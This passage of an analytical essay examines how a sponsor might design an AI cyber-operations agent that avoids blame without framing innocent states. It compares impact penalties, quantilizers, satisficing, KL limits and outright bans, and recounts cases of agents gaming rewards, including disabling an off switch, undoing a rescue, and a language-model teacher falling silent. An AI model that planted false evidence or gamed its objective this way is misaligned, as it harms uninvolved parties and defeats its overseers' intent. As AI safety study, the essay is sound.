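| Framing O | 0.59 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Fabricated alibi | 0.55 | 1.91 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| All suspicion split between T and O | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

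Lower scores are better, and only in the last column does the clean operation have the lowest.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proposed a reward of the same form. One version replaces *V*(*s*′) with the smaller of *V*(*s*′) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the initial state. The agent then loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start and gains nothing for leaving them better off.

Turner and colleagues penalized improvements in their agent's own prospects as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off improves its prospects. When they penalized only decreases, their agent disabled the off switch. That reason does not apply to the prospects of the third state, T. Penalizing improvements there would punish the agent for leaving truthful evidence that cleared T.

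### Choosing the baseline

The penalty on increases depends on the baseline used to measure them, and a poor choice of baseline can create new problems. The first baseline Krakovna and colleagues considered was the state of the world when the agent starts. In one of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Agents penalized for changes from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have been a change. *Low impact agency* (2023) sets this baseline aside because of such interference.

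The next candidate is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that would have broken if left on a belt. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, a stepwise baseline that *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues show in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that this baseline can remove a good reason to undo harm. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise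 baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

The same could happen in a cyber operation if the agent briefly had to use a server that investigators associate with T. A stepwise penalty would apply once and give the agent no reason to remove the evidence later. The sponsor would do better to judge the whole operation against one baseline.

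If that baseline were inaction, there would be no attack and the defender would suspect nobody. All suspicion of T and O after an attack would count as an increase, so the penalty would become λ(T + O), the simple version that failed. With λ above 1, the agent would complete its mission and then reveal its sponsor, much as the other agent put the vase back on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose testing for this kind of problem by removing the reward for the task and checking whether the default course of action is still best under the penalty alone. If the default is the clean operation, the simple penalty fails this test because it is smallest when the defender is certain that S did it. The penalty on increases passes because it is zero for a clean operation.

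The sponsor could use as its baseline either a clean operation or the same operation with nothing planted. The two are identical if the agent can erase every trace, but they differ if some traces have to stay, such as the code that the agent could not remove in the earlier example. The table compares the scores at λ = 2 when some traces remain.

| Plan | Suspicion of S, T and O | Baseline: no attack | Baseline: clean operation | Baseline: same operation, nothing planted |
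|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all the sponsor's traces | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Erase what can be erased, plant nothing | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plant evidence that restores the prior | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Frame T | 0.38, 0.58, 0.04 | 1.62 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

Under the clean-operation baseline, the agent can move 0.30 of suspicion from S to innocent parties without incurring a penalty, because suspicion of them starts below the levels the penalty allows. Under the last baseline, any evidence against them adds more to the penalty than the agent gains from it, so the agent erases what evidence it can and plants none.

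The last baseline has its own weakness if the sponsor calculates it separately for each plan. If the agent can erase everything else, the borrowed tool that defeated the path-specific objective also lowers the score here, to 0.31, without a penalty. A fixed baseline of 0.30 for T and 0.20 for O would raise the plan's score to 0.84, because it penalizes the rise in suspicion of T whatever the cause.

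The sponsor could combine the two by fixing the baseline before the agent starts planning. It would estimate what the defender would believe if the agent used ordinary tools, erased everything it could and planted nothing. But if the estimate overstated suspicion of T by 0.10, the agent could move that much suspicion from S to T without penalty. If it understated suspicion of T, an agent with λ above 1 could gain by planting evidence against S.

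The defender's suspicions may also change during a long operation for reasons unrelated to the agent. If T threatened the victim and the defender's prior for T rose from 0.30 to 0.45, an outdated baseline would penalize the agent for the increase. Like the agent that took the sushi, this agent would then have a reason to interfere, here by directing investigators toward S.

The operation still does harm even if the baseline is well chosen. Krakovna and colleagues intend their baseline to represent what happens by default, which can include bad outcomes. After a clean operation, the defender thinks there is a 30 percent chance that T was responsible for S's attack, and the penalty doesn't count this as harm.

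*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. The sponsor would then measure its agent against its own officers, and the agent could frame T if those officers would have done so.

### How large the weight has to be

A weight λ above 1 is enough only because the score counts each point of suspicion of S as one point. If the sponsor counts it as *w* points, λ has to be above *w*, or the agent will go back to framing. For example, a sponsor that makes avoiding blame ten times as important needs a λ above 10.

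The penalty may need a much larger weight if the sponsor, S, cares only about being named. Suppose S loses 1 point if it is named, and the defender names S when its suspicion of S is above 0.40. A clean operation leaves that suspicion at 0.50, so S loses the full point. Moving 0.10 of the suspicion to T avoids that loss but adds a penalty of 0.10λ, so λ has to be above 10 to prevent the framing. With a cutoff of 0.49, λ has to be above 100. The closer the cutoff is to 0.50, the less framing the agent needs to keep S from being named, so no single weight is enough for every cutoff.

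A very large penalty weight λ can lead the agent to incriminate its sponsor. This doesn't happen in the example, where a clean operation incurs no penalty, but in practice the outcome of a clean operation is uncertain. Suppose investigators sometimes find a coincidental clue, so that a clean operation is equally likely to leave T at 0.40 or 0.20, with O staying at 0.20. The average penalty is then 0.05λ, because a rise of 0.10 in T is penalized and a fall earns no credit. If λ is above about 2.8, the agent does better to leave enough of the sponsor's traces to keep T at 0.30 even when the clue points to T. This raises suspicion of S to 0.64 on average.

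Turner and colleagues found a similar upper limit in their gridworlds, where an agent with λ above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal. Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is worst in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects. An international investigation may be such an environment. The more chance affects its result, the harder it is for the sponsor to find a weight that prevents framing without making the agent incriminate S.

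The penalty also raises suspicion of the sponsor by more when investigators know its habits. Against the alert defender, giving up framing raises average suspicion of S from 0.50 to 0.71. A weight above 1 still stops the agent from framing T if the baseline is what this defender would believe after a clean operation. A sponsor that cares more about the extra 0.21 than about T has a reason to set the weight lower.

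## The case for limiting how hard the agent optimizes

An agent would prefer framing T to a clean operation only if it insisted on the lowest suspicion it could get. An agent that settled for a fairly low level of suspicion might never frame anyone. The sponsor could therefore keep the original score and limit how hard the agent pursues it. The calculations below again use invented numbers.

### Picking at random from the better plans

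Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed one version of this idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Taylor called the resulting agent a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan before any optimization. The base might reflect how likely a human would be to choose each plan. The agent then takes three steps:

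1. It ranks the plans by score.
2. It keeps the best ones, going down the list until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If *q* is 100 percent, the agent imitates the base. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer that can choose any plan whose probability in the base is above zero.

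The appeal of the method is a limit on how much harm it can add. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of plan *a* and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The plans that survive the cut have a combined base probability of *q*, so the agent divides each one's probability by *q* to make the total 1. The other plans get zero. No plan's probability can therefore exceed *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that plan *a* does, and is never negative, then

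expected harm = sum of *P*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ sum of [*D*(*a*)/*q*] × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base

The expected harm from a quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base when *q* is 10 percent, and at most a hundred times when *q* is 1 percent. The designer doesn't have to specify the harm, so the limit covers kinds of damage that nobody thought of. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit achieves a better average score, because a quantilizer raises the probability of the best plans as far as the limit allows and drops the rest.

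Suppose that of the plans the sponsor's human operators would produce, 2 percent frame T, 48 percent are clean operations and 50 percent are open ones. The framing plans score best, so a cutoff by score always keeps them.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of framing T | Average suspicion of S |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent (imitation) | 2 percent | 0.69 |
| 50 percent | 4 percent | 0.49 |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.43 |
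| 2 percent | 100 percent | 0.135 |

Lowering *q* from 100 to 50 percent removes the open operations. Average suspicion of S falls by 0.20, while the chance of framing rises by only two percentage points. Below 50 percent the agent starts to discard clean operations, and any further improvement in its score comes from framing T more often.

The best value of *q* depends on how bad the sponsor considers a false flag. If it rates certain blame as a harm of 1 and each false flag as an additional harm of between 0.365 and about 10, it does best with *q* at exactly 50 percent. If it rates a false flag as worse than that, it should have the agent imitate its operators. A real sponsor would find the right value harder to work out, because it would have to know what share of its operators' plans were open.

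### Whose plans form the base

*Embedded Agency* compares the base to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but someone who searches hard for the best one by a flawed standard may be left choosing among only bad ones. The paper also raises the question of where a trustworthy base would come from.

The obvious source of base plans for a cyber operation is the sponsor's own intelligence service, and intelligence services have used false flags. If 20 percent of the plans in the base framed T and those plans scored highest, a quantilizer would frame T 40 percent of the time with *q* at 50 percent, and every time with *q* at 10 percent. The guarantee would still hold, but it only limits the agent's behavior relative to that of people who already frame others fairly often. Operators told to avoid blame also have much the same incentive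 to frame others as the agent does, so plans written under that instruction may be a worse base than plans written without it.

The sponsor could have reviewers remove the framing plans first, since a plan with a base probability of zero stays at zero however well it scores. But reviewers could miss some, such as plans that use borrowed tools associated with T, and those would still score best. If reviewers caught nine out of ten framing plans in the original base, about 0.2 percent of the remaining plans would frame T. A quantilizer with *q* at 10 percent would then frame T about 2 percent of the time instead of 20, which is still no better than the unreviewed operators.

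### Where the guarantee is weak

The limit of 1/*q* applies to a single choice. At 4 percent per operation, the chance of at least one false flag in 25 operations is 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for the operators at 2 percent. The increase can be much larger if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose a convincing trail to T requires four choices pointing the same way, and the operators make all four in 2 percent of operations. With *q* at 50 percent for each step, each choice can become twice as likely, so the combination can become 16 times as likely, or 32 percent. To keep the figure at 4 percent, the agent has to quantilize over the whole operation as one plan. MIRI mentions repeated games as a known weakness of ordinary quantilizers.

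Another weakness is that the base may be dangerous. If one in a thousand ordinary operations starts a war, a quantilizer with *q* at 10 percent could raise that to one in a hundred.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides what the designer wants into an explicit part, the score, and an implicit part that the score leaves out. Carey finds that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the implicit part can make a plan much worse than its score suggests but not much better. Harm to T fits this description. If hidden benefits could be unlimited but hidden losses could not, either pure optimization or pure imitation would give a better guarantee. If neither had a limit, only imitation would give any guarantee.

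Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with misleading scores. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, so an agent trained on the score stayed on a hill and never went to the finish line. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which agents could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers that had learned from recorded human play did better at the intended task than the ordinary optimizer in all three games. But they did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping robot game, with *q* at 1 percent. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximate true quantilizers.

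LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment on Forethought's newsletter calls how to train one an open problem. For moderate values of *q*, a simple approximation is to draw a hundred plans from a model of the operators, score them all, and choose at random from the best ten. But the model may not match the operators. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, warns that using a generative model as the base could forfeit the formal guarantee and lead to sampling the plans of deceptive agents. Jermyn also expects the performance gain to be small compared with that from training a larger model for longer.

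### Accepting any plan that meets a target

The sponsor could instead set a level of suspicion it can tolerate and let the agent stop at any plan that achieves it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as aiming for a range of acceptable outcomes instead of the best one, so reaching that range changes what the agent does next.

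The result then depends on the target. If the sponsor asks for suspicion of at most 0.20, a clean operation doesn't qualify because it leaves suspicion at 0.50. Only framing T, framing O and fabricating an alibi qualify. If the sponsor asks for at most 0.50, the clean operation qualifies, but so do the other three. An agent that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may or may not frame T, depending on its search order. If it picks at random from the acceptable plans in the original base, it frames T 4 percent of the time, because this makes it equivalent to a quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent.

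A target that no plan can meet is also dangerous. In the 2026 satisficing model, an agent repeatedly chooses among uncertain options, and it keeps exploring when the target is too high. An agent that kept searching for a way to reduce suspicion to 0.05 would have more time to devise elaborate forgeries.

Uncertainty can also turn a satisficer back into an optimizer. Suppose the target is to keep suspicion of S at or below 0.50. Because investigators' reactions vary, a clean operation is equally likely to leave suspicion at 0.45 or 0.55, so it meets the target half the time. Framing T has a 20 percent risk of exposure and meets the target the other 80 percent of the time. An agent that maximizes its chance of meeting the target will frame T.

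To rule this out, the sponsor might add a lower limit, so that suspicion of 0.135 also counts as a failure. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops agents that aim for target values on average. But an agent that has to keep average suspicion at 0.50 could frame T in 52 percent of its operations and leave all the sponsor's traces in the rest, so the limits would have to apply to each operation separately. Even then, the agent could plant evidence to offset any traces it had to leave.

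MIRI also discusses the objection that a satisficer may build or hire an optimizer, since optimizing is a very effective way to meet a target. The sponsor's agent could hand the job to another agent that minimizes blame without limit. A quantilizer is less likely to hand off the job this way if human operators seldom would.

### Penalizing departures from a base policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization in a softer way. They start with a base policy, which gives the probability of each action, and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. The penalty is normally the KL divergence, the measure used earlier for changes in the defender's beliefs. Here it compares the agent's probabilities for each plan with the base probabilities. The agent maximizes

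λ × (average score) − KL divergence from the base

where λ is now the optimization strength. A low λ keeps the agent close to the base and a high λ lets it pursue the score. The solution multiplies each plan's base probability by exp(λ × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper about training image generators, gives the resulting ratio between any two options. For framing and a clean operation it is

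*P*(framing) / *P*(clean) = [*D*(framing) / *D*(clean)] × exp(λ × 0.365)

since framing improves the score by 0.365. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the base contains 2 percent framing plans and 98 percent clean operations. At a strength of 2, the exponential is 2.08 and the agent frames T about 4 percent of the time. At a strength of 10, the exponential is 38.5 and the figure is 44 percent. At 20 it is 97 percent.

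The effect of the KL penalty depends on the size of the score gap, whereas a quantilizer's choices depend only on the ranking. If a perfect forgery reduced suspicion of S to zero, the gap would be 0.50, and an agent with a strength of 10 would frame T 75 percent of the time. A quantilizer with *q* at 10 percent would still do so 20 percent of the time. A sponsor using the KL penalty would therefore have to reconsider the strength whenever its agent got better at forging evidence.

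### The right amount of optimization

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the most detailed recent theory of why limits might be necessary. In their model, the designer's true reward assigns a value to every possible outcome, but the agent learns how the world works and then chooses the policy that scores best on a proxy for that reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two benchmarks. The "contemporary value" is the best true performance of a policy that reflects no information about the world or the designer's aims. A robot with an untrained network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best true performance an agent can achieve by skillfully pursuing an objective unrelated to the designer's. They expect this to be much worse, because a highly capable robot might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance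 is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values.

Their first theorem concerns how much the proxy has to convey. If the agent's expected performance reaches the threshold *v*, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/*p*) × [*v* × log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) × log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))]

Here *u* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *p* is the highest average chance, over the worlds it might face, that a well-informed agent would have of bringing about any single outcome. The expression in square brackets is related to the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since most will turn out to be impossible to reach.

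If *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.3 bits. If *p* is also one in a million, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 million bits. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Each outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs that might take terabytes to describe, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of these outcomes.

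The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is safe doesn't help predict whether a nearly identical one is. It also assumes that what the agent can bring about is independent of what the designer wants, that the reward depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent produced it, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could do better by correcting the proxy as the agent works, or by having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

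A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, but different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* now refers to reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. The paper argues that *p* may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

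That argument is less convincing for the blame example. "The agent plants nothing" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent can almost always reach one of them. With *p* close to 1, the bound is only a few bits, so the theorems don't show that a sponsor would need an impossible amount of information to rule out framing. Marklund and colleagues say that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they know about it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list.

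The third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law," covers agents that maximize the proxy minus a KL penalty. If the designer can convey any information at all, some proxy within the designer's information limit, optimized at some strength above zero, will give better results than the contemporary value. In a world with finitely many policies and outcomes, the only other condition is that the policies in the base differ in how well they actually perform. Optimizing slightly for a partly accurate proxy then shifts the agent toward the better policies.

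The blame example behaves similarly. If the base has the original mix of 2 percent framing, 48 percent clean and 50 percent open plans, and the sponsor considers a false flag as bad as certain blame, the sponsor's expected loss is 0.71 when the agent imitates the base. The loss falls to 0.64 at a strength of 3, rises to 0.89 at a strength of 10 and reaches 1.14 with no limit. The quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent does best, at 0.53, because it eliminates the open operations while only doubling the chance of framing.

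Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and optimization strength exist. It does not show how to find them or establish that the sponsor's instruction is a suitable proxy. The theorem also uses the best uninformed policies as its base, and these could neither assemble a false trail nor complete the mission. Human operators can do both, so using their plans as the base loses some of the safety that the theorem assumes.

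### When the base is an imitation

A sponsor would probably have to train a model to predict what its operators would do and use that model as the base. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that using such a model undermines the penalty. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot be sure what people would do, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. An agent that stays close to the imitator can still take those actions.

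Suppose the operators would never frame anyone, but in an unfamiliar network the model imitating them gives framing a probability of 2 percent. Every calculation that started from a 2 percent base then applies, even though the operators are blameless. The agent can make framing certain while diverging from the imitator by only 3.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 50. Its divergence from the real operators is infinite if there is any chance that it frames someone, because they never would.

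The main theorem in the 2024 paper concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about human behavior and favors those with short programs. If something unprecedented and simple to describe happens, some policy achieves almost the highest possible score while staying within a limited total divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mostly on how much code it takes to describe the event and the score, not on how long the agent acts.

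The proof takes any hypothesis about the operators and constructs a variant in which they behave the same way until the new event, then pursue the score. The variant needs only a little more code, and no past data can count against it, so the imitator must give it some weight. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. An agent that breaks into one unfamiliar network after another would encounter such events regularly.

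Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The base model, Mixtral, also wrote the student's lines. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, it did the same with moderate success. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, so a longer conversation gave no protection. Another language model judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time.

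A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the base model would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often, which suggests that the agent stayed closer to the model than to the people the model imitates. They acknowledge that silence is a simple behavior for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem's imitator is also far more thorough than any real system.

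One proposed solution is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the operators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models describes the operators correctly and the operators would never frame anyone, the agent would incur an infinite penalty for doing so. Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator, and it would not protect T from an agent whose operators sometimes use false flags.

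Later experiments with ordinary penalties are also discouraging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained language models to score well with an automated judge and tried four weights for the KL penalty. According to a stronger judge not used in training, the models exploited the first judge in similar ways at every weight. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which a stronger penalty lowered a model's accuracy from 98 to 82 percent. The penalty keeps a model close to the base model's mix of good and bad behavior, so it helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise produce. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty restricts what a model can learn, and proposes guiding training toward regions where the proxy is more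 accurate.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect this kind of limit to be worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning along with the harmful part. A quantilizer cannot distinguish a rare brilliant plan from a rare harmful one. If only one in a thousand of the operators' plans contained an excellent way into the victim's network, a quantilizer with *q* at 50 percent would use it at most once in 500 operations, while framing T in 20 of those 500.

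## The case for forbidding framing outright

Penalties and limits on optimization are meant to make framing unattractive or rare, but they leave it among the agent's options. A sponsor that never wants T framed could instead remove every framing plan before the agent scores any plans. The agent would then pick the remaining plan that puts the least suspicion on S. In the invented example, that is the clean operation, with a suspicion of 0.50.

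### A filter instead of a price

A penalty deters framing only if it stays large enough relative to how much the sponsor cares about avoiding blame. A sponsor could easily set the penalty in a quiet year and then care far more about blame in a crisis. A strong enough concern about blame can outweigh any finite penalty. A filter avoids this problem because it removes plans that involve framing before the agent compares its options.

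A filter forbids framing even when framing would prevent a catastrophe, such as a war between the victim and S, and this is the obvious objection to it. But a victim ready to fight S might also be ready to fight T, so higher stakes do not clearly favor framing. The agent would also be the one estimating the stakes, and if framing were penalized rather than forbidden, an exaggerated estimate would be enough to make it frame T.

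A filter blocks only the framing plans it recognizes. Any framing plan it misses scores better than the clean operation, so the agent will choose it. If the filter catches 99 percent of framing plans and its errors are independent, an agent that devises 100 different ones has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past it. A filter therefore works better with an agent that searches less hard, such as a quantilizer.

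The filter also has to apply to the agent's actions rather than their effects on T. Every operation carries some risk that investigators will wrongly blame T, so banning all such risk would rule out every plan. Banning risks above 5 percent would require forecasting what the defender will believe, which is hard to do and to check. The sponsor can enforce a ban on planting evidence without that forecast.

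### What the ban should cover

Ward and colleagues (2023) formally define deception as intentionally causing a false belief. An open operation does not fit this definition, since it moves the defender toward the truth. A clean operation keeps the defender from learning who did it but leaves its suspicions unchanged. Framing T fits the definition because the defender comes to believe something false about T, and S escapes suspicion as a result.

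The definition is too broad to use. An intruder who stays hidden wants the victim to believe that its network is secure, so nearly every covert operation would count as deceptive. The ban has to cover only false beliefs about who was responsible.

Intent is easier to test in a planning program than in a person. The sponsor can fix the defender's verdict in the agent's model, so that nothing the agent leaves behind can change it, and see whether the agent still chooses the same plan. An agent that was planting evidence against T would stop, since planting it takes effort and would no longer achieve anything. Path-specific objectives use a similar counterfactual to score plans, but here the sponsor would use it to limit which plans the agent may consider.

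It is less clear how confident the defender must become before it has a false belief. Suppose the agent leaves a faint trail that is only twice as probable if T did it as if anyone else did. This raises the defender's suspicion of T from 0.30 to 0.46, so it still thinks T is probably innocent. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that view, a defender that imposed sanctions on T at 0.46 might count as believing in its guilt, while a more cautious one would not. A ban would do better to cover any deliberate increase in suspicion of an innocent party, because it should not depend on how cautious the defender is.

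Some definitions of deception leave out intent, so nobody has to work out what the agent was trying to do. The 2023 survey counts an AI system as deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), looks at whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. But if a coincidental clue led the defender to punish T, and S benefited, the 2025 definition might apply to a clean operation. The 2023 definition is less likely to apply, because it covers only systems that cause false beliefs systematically.

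The simplest rule is to forbid all fabricated evidence about who was responsible. A ban that mentions only framing would miss a fabricated alibi, and it might miss an invented culprit, such as Guccifer 2.0, the online persona that Russian operatives used when they breached the Democratic National Committee. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in The Cipher Brief, reserves the term "false flag" for pretending to be a real actor, because the victim may retaliate against that actor. Nobody can retaliate against an invented hacker, but any suspicion diverted from S still falls on someone else, perhaps a state that the defender thinks is behind the persona.

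### Shared tools and other countries' servers

Hiding can resemble impersonation even when the agent fabricates nothing. Price (2020), in an article on the law of deception in cyberspace, notes that a soldier may use camouflage to blend into a city but may not pose as a civilian in a crowd. In computer networks, which are artificial and mostly civilian, the two are often the same act, because an intruder avoids detection by looking like ordinary traffic.

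How much a disguise shifts blame depends on how many suspects it fits. A tool common to every suspect does not help identify the culprit. If S and T are equally likely to use a tool and O is one tenth as likely, finding it raises the probability that S is responsible from 0.50 to 0.61, and that T is from 0.30 to 0.37. Using the tool would make the agent's sponsor, S, look more guilty, so the agent has no reason to choose it to avoid blame.

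Servers in T's territory are a harder case. A server's location is weak evidence, but it may have some value. If a server there is 1.5 times as probable under T as under S or O, suspicion of T rises to 0.39 and suspicion of S falls to 0.43. An agent might choose the server for its speed or because it casts suspicion on T, and the defender would find the same evidence either way. Running the planner again with the verdict held fixed could distinguish the two motives.

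| What the agent does | Leaves a misleading clue? | Chooses it for that effect? | Under a ban on deliberate misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves or erases the sponsor's traces | No | No | Permitted |
| Plants evidence against T | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Fabricates an alibi or a culprit | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |
| Uses a tool common to all suspects | No | No | Permitted |
| Uses a server in T for its speed | Slightly | No | Permitted |
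| Uses a server in T to shift suspicion | Slightly | Yes | Forbidden |
| Uses T's own tools for the access they give | Yes | No | Permitted |

The last row shows a serious gap, since a borrowed tool harms T as much as a forged one. A stricter ban could exclude anything that investigators associate with one particular uninvolved state, whatever the agent's motive for using it. This ban would be easier to enforce, but the sponsor would lose some useful tools.

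### Turla and the Iranian tools

Turla, a hacking group widely associated with Russia, shows how valuable such tools can be. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described Turla's use of two programs, Neuron and Nautilus, in advisories in late 2017 and early 2018. Later analysis by the NCSC, the American National Security Agency (NSA) and others found that the programs were very likely Iranian. Both agencies announced this on October 21, 2019, the NCSC in *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* and the NSA in its own advisory.

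According to NSA (2019), Turla first tried the Iranian programs on victims it had already broken into with its own toolkit, Snake, and then used them against new ones. It searched for Iranian backdoors at more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries and used some of those it found to gain a foothold. It also broke into the Iranian hackers' own systems and copied files that included lists of their current victims. The people behind the Iranian tools almost certainly didn't know about this and weren't complicit.

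Most of this makes sense even if Turla did not want Iran blamed. Using someone else's backdoor saves the work of breaking in, and the two groups had overlapping interests in the Middle East. The NSA concluded that Turla was pursuing its own intelligence requirements, and did not accuse it of trying to incriminate Iran. If Turla did want Iran blamed, it was careless, because it operated some of the implants from servers associated with it, and some victims also had Snake on their networks.

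Turla's use of Iranian programs against new victims is more ambiguous. Turla already had a working toolkit, so it may have chosen the Iranian tools partly for the cover they gave. Baliga and colleagues treat the case as an example of one attacker imitating another. The advisories support only the narrower conclusion that Turla's methods could hide its role and cast suspicion on Iran. The public evidence does not establish that Turla meant to cast that suspicion, so under a definition based on intent, the case is one of hiding and only possibly one of framing.

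A ban on deliberate misdirection would still let an agent do everything Turla did, as long as it did so for the access. The stricter ban would rule out both the borrowed programs and the borrowed backdoors. An intelligence service would probably resist giving those up, for the access they provide rather than the disguise.

### What the law of war forbids

The sponsor might hope to avoid drafting a ban by telling its agent to obey international law. The relevant treaty, Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, governs armed conflict between states.

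Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that he is entitled to protection under the law of war, or must grant it to someone else, with the intent to betray that confidence. One of the treaty's examples is feigning protected status by using the signs, emblems or uniforms of a neutral state. The article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

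A forged trail to T is hard to fit into this definition. Perfidy exploits the belief that somebody deserves protection, whereas framing persuades the defender that T is an attacker. The operation also might not kill, injure or capture anyone, and *Scenario 15*, an analysis by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia (CCDCOE), notes that the prohibition does not cover damage to property. If the defender bombed T in response, the people killed would not be the sponsor's adversaries. Planted evidence seems closer to the misinformation that the article allows.

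Experts disagree about how Article 37 applies to computers. Price describes an attacker who sends malware disguised as a manufacturer's update to the pacemakers of enemy officials. Most of the experts who considered such a case for the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, thought it would be perfidy. Others disagreed because the attack deceived only a machine, and Price agrees with them. The dispute makes little difference to framing, which is meant to deceive human investigators but does not invite the kind of confidence the rule protects.

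Article 39(1) comes closer, because it prohibits using the flags, military emblems, insignia or uniforms of neutral states, or of other states outside the conflict, in an armed conflict. The CCDCOE analysis points out that this rule forbids any use, while the rule on an enemy's emblems forbids only improper use. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* covers neutral emblems in Rule 127 and leaves open whether the rule applies in civil wars. The manual is not a treaty, but its experts meant it as an objective restatement of existing law.

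The difficulty is deciding what counts as an emblem. The word usually means a visual object that indicates a connection to a state. *Scenario 15*, which considers altered symbols in an enemy's troop-tracking system, sets out two readings. The narrow one covers only concrete visual objects, which excludes codes and passwords. The broad one includes electronic identifiers that people see on a screen, and one scholar would also include domain names and formal email signatures. The broad reading might cover a forged message bearing T's military insignia. Neither reading seems to cover malware that resembles T's, or a tool that investigators associate with T.

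Article 39(3) of the treaty also leaves the existing rules on espionage unchanged. Article 36 requires states to check whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful, but legal reviewers would have little reason to reject an agent for framing another state if the law does not prohibit framing.

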